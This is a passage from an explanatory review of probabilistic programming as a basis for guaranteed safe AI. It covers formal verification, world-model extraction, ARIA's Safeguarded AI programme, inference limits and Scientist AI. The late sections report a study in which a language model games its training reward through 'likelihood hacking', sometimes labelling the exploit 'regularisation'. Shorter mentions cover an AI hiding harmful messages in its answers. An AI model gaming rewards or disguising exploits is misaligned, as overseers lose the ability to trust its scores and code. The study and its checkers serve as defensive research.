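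Steve Omohundro, another co-author, suggested a simpler approach in a comment on Ammann's post. A DNA synthesis machine could be built to make only sequences that a biosafety board has approved. Engineers could plausibly verify such a machine, but the proof would not cover the biology, which the board would have to judge.

The AI safety researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where the proposal was drafted and declined to sign it. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says the biology involved is far beyond the state of the art. In a comment on Ammann's post, he complained that advocates use well-understood, closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but powerful general AI to argue that it is important. He called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. In the post, Ammann partly concedes the point about domains, recommending the approach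 for electricity grids and supply chains but advising against it for chatbots because natural language is too open.

The original paper answers the complexity objection more generally. It argues that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, but people may also trust a "guarantee" more than a test, so a wrong assumption could do more damage. The paper also argues that an AI could carry out a complicated, dangerous plan only if the world were predictable enough for the plan to work, in which case an accurate model must be possible. But the AI's model might be one that no person could write down. An attacker also needs only one plan that works, while a proof of safety has to cover every way an output could cause harm.

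### World models inside capable agents

People might be able to extract the world model from the AI itself. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. They also show how to recover this model from the agent's choices, without looking inside the agent.

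The method offers the agent pairs of incompatible goals. Suppose a button sometimes opens a door. An observer asks the agent to press the button 100 times and lets it choose between two goals, having the door open at most 30 times or having it open more than 30 times. A competent agent picks the more likely goal. The observer then repeats the choice with thresholds other than 30, and the threshold at which the agent switches goals shows roughly how often the button works.

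If *P* is the true probability that an action leads to a particular result, the error in the recovered figure is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Here *n* is the number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence, and δ is the largest fraction by which its success rate falls short of the best possible. For *n* = 51, δ = 0.1 and *P* = 0.5, the error is at most about 0.105. With the same *n* and δ, the error for an event with a probability of 0.001 could be as large as 0.0067, nearly seven times the probability. This is a serious limitation for safety, which often depends on rare events.

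Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method on agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. The average error was low, and it fell as the agents learned to pursue longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. The theorem assumes a finite, fully observable environment whose rules don't change. An agent that deliberately chose badly when questioned would also violate the theorem's assumptions.

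This result weakens the contrast between AI systems that have a world model and those that merely react, since a sufficiently capable neural network must have an implicit model. But people still can't read that model. The extraction method produces a table of probabilities for moving between predefined states, and the table for any realistic environment would be enormous. Richens and colleagues suggest that extracted models could support proposals such as guaranteed safe AI. These models might be more accurate than a hand-written probabilistic program, but they would be much harder to audit.

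### People and Knightian uncertainty

Human behaviour is especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that any model of it could be both readable and highly accurate, and note that such a model would amount to a general AI. They propose listing what people might do without specifying how likely each action is. For example, a model for a self-driving car could allow a pedestrian to walk or run in any direction up to a certain speed. The verifier would have to show that the car is safe whichever way the pedestrian moves within those limits.

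This is a form of Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, in which no single probability applies to an unknown. It gives different answers from ordinary probability. Suppose the dam's engineers think there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that heavy rain comes in long storms. Averaging over both possibilities gives a flood risk of about 5.7 in a million, and the schedule passes. If the engineers cannot put a number on that chance, the verifier must assume long storms, and the schedule fails.

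Standard PPLs cannot express this directly, because every `sample` statement needs a probability distribution. A programmer can put a prior on an unknown probability, but the program then averages over that prior. Researchers are working on languages that keep the two kinds of uncertainty separate, and Dalrymple and colleagues cite several examples.

A model can also be too cautious. If an AI gives people advice and the model allows them to react in any way at all, some of those reactions will be harmful, so the verifier will reject almost everything. Ammann suggests that an AI that might hide harmful messages in its answers should have to prove that each answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or refuse, so it could communicate at most one bit of information. As a commenter on the post pointed out, this would restrict the AI to tasks with a single provably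 correct answer, and it is unclear how much useful work that includes.

### Explicit models in open environments

*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025), which deals with robots and self-driving cars, also identifies caution as the main problem. A city street can produce an enormous variety of situations, and the dangerous ones are rare. To be sure of covering them all, engineers have to widen an explicit model until it treats many safe situations as dangerous. The proof may still be valid, but the limit it puts on the risk is too high to be useful.

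He and colleagues propose formal proofs only for situations that are simple enough. For the rest, developers would draw scenarios from an implicit model, such as a generative AI trained on real driving, and use statistics to bound the remaining risk. Simple sampling would be very slow. For example, showing with 95% confidence that an aircraft meets the required standard of one failure per billion flight hours would take about three billion simulated hours without a failure. They therefore recommend methods that concentrate on dangerous scenarios.

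The implicit model still has to match the world. The proposed limit on risk includes separate allowances for too few samples, for differences between the simulated and real machine, and for differences between the simulated and real surroundings. He and colleagues acknowledge that the last is hard to measure. Their approach removes the need to write down assumptions about traffic, but nobody can then read the model to find out which assumptions are wrong.

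### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has been trying to put guaranteed safe AI into practice since 2024 through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, whose first director was Dalrymple. The original plan had three strands. Mathematicians would design languages for world models, specifications and proofs. A non-profit would receive £18 million to develop AI that could use them. Other teams would apply the resulting "gatekeeper" to areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA hoped that success would help build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through such gatekeepers.

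In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon gain the necessary skills without ARIA's help. Ammann, who now directs the programme, published a new plan in May 2026. The plan, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), moves the £18 million to software tools that AI agents and people can use to write and check formal models. Ammann also writes that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

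The new plan starts with cybersecurity. An earlier US military research programme showed that formally verified software could withstand sustained attack, even on a crewed helicopter, but the proofs took a lot of skilled work. AI could now greatly reduce that work. The objections about complexity also largely don't apply to software, because the world model mainly has to describe the program's inputs and what an attacker can do. Hatfield-Dodds supports this kind of work but denies that it can replace other research on AI safety. Ammann hopes to extend the approach later to power grids, transport and medical devices.

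For these more complicated systems, the programme hopes to use category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together. Engineers use many kinds of model, including differential equations, networks of probabilities and diagrams of concurrent processes. Ammann wants a common foundation that lets people and AI agents combine all of these models and that covers both ordinary probability and Knightian uncertainty.

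Probabilistic programming has only a small explicit part in ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. The programme's web page lists 22 theory projects, and only one has probabilistic programs in its title. Vineet Rajani and Dominic Orchard at the University of Kent lead that project, which uses types (labels that a computer can check without running the program) to analyse probabilistic programs quantitatively. Several other projects deal with probability more broadly. Sam Staton at Oxford leads one on category theory and probability, and Ohad Kammar at Edinburgh leads one on the programme's core mathematical representation. Both have also published research on the theory of probabilistic programming languages.

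The plan also covers scientific models of epidemics, the climate and the economy, where PPLs are already useful. Ammann says the causes in these areas are so uncertain that the aim of verification may have to shift "from correctness to consistency". A consistency proof could show that the parts of an epidemic model do not contradict one another, but people would still need data to find out whether it is true.

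## Limits of scale: slow inference and models written by AI

An accurate, readable model is of little use if nobody can calculate what it predicts. Slow inference has been the main practical obstacle to probabilistic programming, and the work of writing the models has been almost as large a one. Graphics processors now help speed up inference, and language models help write the probabilistic models, though language models have also raised programs' scores without improving their predictions.

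### Questions with no fast answer

A probabilistic program can flip *n* fair coins, treat them as answers to yes/no questions, and observe that the answers satisfy a logical formula. The marginal likelihood is then the number of solutions divided by 2^*n*, so any algorithm that computes it exactly can also count the solutions. Problems this hard are called #P-hard, and no known method is fast in every case. *Semantic Bayesian World Models* (Soru, 2026) proposes a web of shared probabilistic beliefs and lists this hardness among its main unsolved problems.

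Drawing samples from the posterior instead of computing it can also be hard. *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* (Ackerman, Freer and Roy, 2010) gives an example from cryptography. A program draws a random string of bits and puts it through a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. If the user observes the output, each posterior sample is a string that produces it. A fast sampler could therefore reverse the function, and much of modern cryptography depends on nobody being able to do that.

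Many useful models have structure that makes inference easier. In Russell's burglar alarm example, the houses in a region are independent once we know whether there was an earthquake, so a computer can handle them one at a time.

With continuous quantities, the answer may be uncomputable, however long the computer runs. Suppose a coin flip decides whether a program outputs a random fraction or a random irrational number. The exact output is enough to tell how the coin landed. But any finite sequence of its digits is consistent with both cases, and a computer can read only finitely many digits before it answers.

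The main result of Ackerman and colleagues is stronger. They construct two random quantities that a computer can sample to any accuracy, but whose conditional probabilities no algorithm can compute. Roughly, they encode each program's halting time in the digits of a number, so that a program that halts after a million steps affects only digits around the millionth. Computing the first 100 digits requires simulating only about 100 steps, even if the program never halts. An algorithm for the conditional probabilities would determine which programs eventually halt, and so would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

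Measurement noise usually removes this obstacle. If the error is independent of everything else and has a smooth enough distribution, similar readings give similar answers, and a finite number of digits is enough. The theorem therefore rarely affects models of real sensors, but it matters more for the verifiers in guaranteed safe AI. Ackerman and colleagues show that if an algorithm outputs only true facts about conditional probabilities, they can rewrite its input in an equivalent form for which it outputs nothing informative. So a sound verifier for a fully general language will sometimes fail only because of how someone wrote the model.

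### Walks that take too long

The usual problem is mixing time, the number of steps an MCMC walk needs before its samples reflect the posterior. Suppose two valves are either both open or both closed, with equal probability, and each combination of one open and one closed is a million times less likely. A walk that starts with both open and changes one valve at a time accepts a change about once in a million steps. After half of those changes, the next step reopens the closed valve, so the walk needs about two million steps on average to reach "both closed". Until then, an estimate based on its samples would be that the valves are almost certainly open.

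BLOG's inference algorithm saves work by filling in only the parts of a world that bear on the observations and the query, and by recalculating only the probabilities that each change affects. Even so, Russell wrote in *Unifying Logic and Probability* that generic inference "remains too slow". Most real applications needed a specially designed way of proposing changes, as NET-VISA did.

He reported that a compiler that generated separate inference code for each BLOG model had made inference more than 100 times faster. This helps a lot if a model is already close to practical, but little if inference time grows exponentially with the model's size. If a computer has to check every combination of yes/no variables, a hundredfold speedup lets it handle only six more variables in the same time.

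### Better guesses

SMC also depends on good guesses. It weights each guess by its probability under the model divided by the probability that the guessing procedure would produce it. Ordinary SMC therefore needs a guessing procedure simple enough for the computer to calculate the second probability. A procedure with several random stages may reach the same guess by many routes, and adding up the probabilities of all the routes can be very slow.

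*SMCP3* (Lew, Matheos and colleagues, 2023) lets users write the guessing procedure as a probabilistic program. A second program assigns probabilities to the routes that could have led to a given guess. Suppose the model gives a guess a probability of 0.2, and the procedure reaches it by route A with probability 0.3 and by route B with probability 0.1. The correct weight is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. If the second program gives each route a probability of 0.5, the weight is 0.2 × 0.5/0.3 = 0.33 after route A and 0.2 × 0.5/0.1 = 1 after route B. Route A is three times as common, so the weights still average 0.5. If the second program gives the routes their true shares, 0.75 and 0.25, the weight is 0.5 every time. A poor second program makes the weights noisier but does not bias them, as long as it gives every route some chance.

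Gen computes these weights automatically. Lew and colleagues report better estimates with less computation in tracking 3D objects, modelling sequences and clustering data. In a graph of marginal likelihood estimates in MIT News' *Probabilistic AI that knows how well it's working*, SMCP3's estimate was high even with very few particles, while a standard method's estimate rose steeply until it had about six.

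Russell co-wrote the paper, which is linked to his work on assistance games. CHAI, his research centre at Berkeley, explains in *SMCP3* (2023) that a machine can defer to people in the right cases only if it has reliable estimates of its own uncertainty. Matheos told MIT News that the method could also use hard-to-trust algorithms, many of them neural networks, to make guesses. A network might suggest where hidden pedestrians are, and the explicit model would weigh each suggestion. Developers would not have to trust the network's confidence, but weighting the suggestions cannot reveal a pedestrian the network never suggests.

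### Faster chips

Graphics processors (GPUs) perform the same operation on thousands of numbers at once, which suits algorithms that make many independent guesses. *Probabilistic Programming with Vectorized Programmable Inference* (Becker, Huot and colleagues, 2026) presents GenJAX, a relative of Gen for GPUs. The user writes code for one guess, and the compiler turns it into code for many. In a test that estimated a coin's bias from 50 flips using 2,000 guesses, GenJAX took 0.106 milliseconds and hand-written code took 0.105. NumPyro, another PPL that runs on GPUs, took 0.151.

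A harder test used the Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to the state of its neighbours. The task was to take a board of 1,024 by 1,024 cells and find an earlier board that would lead to it, out of 2^1,048,576 candidates. Becker and colleagues wrote an MCMC algorithm that updates many cells at once, choosing groups of cells that do not directly affect one another. After 500 rounds, which took about 2.8 seconds on one consumer graphics card, the program had a board whose next state matched the target in about 93% of cells. The result shows how fast a well-designed algorithm can run, but not that the program's probabilities were accurate, because the test scored a single reconstruction.

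GenJAX is restricted too, because the maximum number of repetitions in a loop must be fixed before the program runs. This is awkward for a radar model with an unknown number of aircraft. Parallel chips also do little for a walk that needs many steps in sequence. If 10,000 walks all start with both valves open and take 100 steps each, almost all of them will end with both valves still open.

### Learning a model's structure

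Faster inference helps only once somebody has a model. Learning a model's numerical parameters is comparatively easy, because the programmer can give an unknown rate a prior and let ordinary inference estimate it. Learning the structure, meaning what exists and what depends on what, is much harder. Even ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ different Bayesian networks. In 2015 Russell still regarded learning as a major bottleneck.

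The marginal likelihood can be used to score candidate structures. Consider two models of ten coin flips. The first assumes a fair coin and gives every sequence a probability of 1/1,024. The second treats the bias as unknown, with every value equally likely. It gives a particular sequence with five heads a probability of 1/2,772, so the simpler model scores higher. It gives a particular sequence with nine heads a probability of 1/110, about nine times the simpler model's figure. The second model can account for a biased coin, but its probabilities over all sequences must sum to 1, so it gives less probability to sequences with roughly equal numbers of heads and tails.

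Language models can suggest plausible structures instead of searching blindly, because their training data include a great deal of science and code. In *From Word Models to World Models* (2023), Wong, Grand and colleagues used a language model to translate English into Church. Given a tug-of-war model like the one in CBMM's tutorial, it turned "Anna beat Ben" into an observation and "How strong is Anna?" into a query, and Church calculated the answer. The language model also wrote new parts of a model from a description, though the paper mostly gives demonstrations rather than measuring how often the translations are right.

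An advantage of this division of labour is that answers computed exactly from one valid program obey the rules of probability. Soru notes that language models' own probability judgements can break those rules and can change when someone rewords a question. Rewording a description may still lead the language model to write a different program.

*Large Language Bayes* (Domke, 2025) handles that uncertainty by using many programs. The user describes a problem informally and supplies data. A language model writes many candidate programs, a PPL performs inference in each, and the system averages their answers, weighting each program by its estimated marginal likelihood. If two programs have marginal likelihoods of 0.02 and 0.01, the first gets twice the weight. In 2026 Kanda and colleagues described a system that restricts what a language model can write, runs standard statistical diagnostics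 on the resulting programs, and uses the results to guide new attempts.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a related safety plan in 2025. Their Scientist AI would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would answer questions by averaging over those theories, weighted by their probability.

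Suppose the leading theory has a 95% probability and predicts that a plan is harmless, while a rival with a 5% probability predicts a 50% chance of disaster. A system that relied only on the leading theory would approve the plan. Averaging the two predictions, weighted by each theory's probability, gives a 2.5% risk of disaster, which is enough to reject the plan. Bengio and colleagues suggest using such estimates to block dangerous actions by other AI systems. This works only if the average includes the rival theory, and there are far too many possible theories to list, so a neural network would have to approximate the average.

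The theories would also need a language to be written in. *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have proposed PPLs for this because they could cover many scientific fields at once. But the study, which ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme supported, also shows how training can go wrong when it rewards an AI for writing programs with a high marginal likelihood.

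### Likelihood hacking

Karwowski and colleagues trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to write models in PyMC, a Python PPL. The data were three yes/no observations. At each training step, the language model wrote about 800 programs. Each program's reward was the logarithm of its marginal likelihood, estimated with an SMC algorithm. Training made the language model more likely to write programs like those with above-average rewards.

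Three coin flips have eight possible outcomes, and a valid model's probabilities for them must sum to 1. If the coin's bias is unknown and every value is equally likely, all heads and all tails each have a probability of 1/4, and the six mixed sequences each have a probability of 1/12, for a total of 1.

Now suppose a program doubles the density of each observation. The figure for every sequence is multiplied by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, so the figures sum to 8, and three heads has an impossible "probability" of 2. The reward rises by ln 8, or about 2.08 nats (units of the natural logarithm), whatever the data are, but the program predicts no better than before. Karwowski and colleagues call this likelihood hacking. They define it as occurring when a program's probabilities over all possible data do not sum (or, for continuous data, integrate) to 1.

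The language model found such programs in both training runs. Every five steps, the researchers took five to ten programs and added up the probabilities each gave to all eight outcomes, which should total 1. By step 5, one of the eight programs they checked in each run failed this test. A valid model of yes/no data can never earn a reward above zero, but some programs earned between 7 nats and the cap of 20. Most used `pm.Potential`, a PyMC command that can add any number to the score. One added a constant 9.21 nats, which multiplies every probability by about 10,000.

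In some programs, the added term had a name such as "regularisation", an ordinary technique for keeping a model simple. A reader who trusted the names could easily miss the problem. Likelihood hacking therefore also shows that an explicit program helps only if somebody checks what each line does.

Exploits remained rare, with only 106 of about 34,600 valid programs earning a reward above zero. The prompt listed `pm.Potential` among the permitted commands, and one exploit in the study's appendix dates from step 0, so the model could already write them when training began. In a second experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote regression models in Stan. It kept producing exploits, including one with a reward of 1,842 when the average was about −3, but training did not make them clearly more common. There is strong evidence that a search for high scores will turn up exploits, but weaker evidence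 that training makes a model rely on them.

Rare exploits can still do harm, because a system that keeps the highest-scoring program will select one. An average like Domke's is also vulnerable, because doubling all three densities in one of two equally good programs gives that program eight times the weight of the other.

### A language that rules out the exploits

Karwowski and colleagues designed a small PPL with three restrictions. A program must observe each data point exactly once, after which it can reuse it as an ordinary value. It cannot add arbitrary numbers to the score. It also cannot add densities together, so every observation must come from a proper probability distribution.

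They prove that no program in this language can hack the likelihood. With three flips, the program's probabilities for the third flip sum to 1 whatever the first two were, so summing over the third flip leaves the probability of the first two. Summing over the second and then the first leaves 1. The full proof extends this argument to programs with branches and continuous data.

If *h* is the true distribution of the data and *q* is the program's, the average score on new data is then

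E[log *q*(*y*)] = E[log *h*(*y*)] − KL(*h* ‖ *q*),

where KL measures how far *q* is from *h*. The first term on the right does not depend on the program, so the only way to raise the average is to predict better. This holds for new data. A valid program can still give a probability of 1 to data its author has already seen, so developers also need to keep some data back for scoring.

The researchers then built checkers for two existing languages, PyMC and Stan. SafePyMC rejected all 20 exploits in a test set and accepted the one honest program. The test was narrow because the exploits came from the highest-scoring programs and relied on `pm.Potential`. PyMC programs can also alter themselves while running, so no such checker can catch everything. SafeStan should give stronger guarantees because Stan's syntax is more restrictive.

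Many existing Stan models also fit SafeStan's rules, including 721 of 1,163 (62%) that needed only minor edits or none. A language model did the translations, and the researchers ran the original and translated versions to confirm that the results matched. The most common obstacle was a prior with an infinite total, such as one that treats all real numbers as equally likely. Replacing these with very wide proper priors, and adding a built-in command for mixtures of distributions, would raise the share to about 80%.

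A program can pass these checks and still be false. A model that gives every flip a 99% chance of heads assigns probabilities that add up to 1, even if the coin is fair. The checks also assume that the computer can calculate the marginal likelihood. For a larger model, it has to rely on an estimate, and training could then favour programs whose scores the inference algorithm overestimates. Unreliable inference could therefore become a security weakness once AI writes the models. Karwowski and colleagues leave the problem of overestimated scores to future work.

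### Readability and predictive accuracy

A program that passes the checks may still be unreadable. The safe language allows any built-in mathematical function, which could include a large neural network. Developers have good reason to use one, since nobody can write down rules for recognising a pedestrian in a photograph. A network might turn the photograph into a list of objects, and explicit code might then predict how they will move. People could read the code, but they would need tests to find out how often the network is wrong.

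The alternative is to write a program that predicts as well as the neural network without containing one. For a complicated subject, that program might have hundreds of thousands of lines. Probably nobody could understand the whole program, even though people could read any single line of it.

People must decide how much accuracy to give up for a shorter program. Suppose a network assigns each day's actual weather a probability of 0.55, and a readable program assigns it 0.50. After a year, the network's marginal likelihood is 1.1³⁶⁵, or about 10¹⁵, times larger, so an average weighted by marginal likelihood would give the readable program almost no weight. A prior that favours short programs can reverse this. If each extra bit of code halves a program's prior probability, a network with a million 16-bit weights would need about 116 million days of data to make up for its length.

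Whether a network outperforms a readable program therefore depends on how much data there is. Images, speech and online behaviour provide enough for a network to do better even under such a prior. Data on rare disasters is scarce, so a readable program may do as well as a network there, but the scarcity also makes it hard to check whether the program is right.
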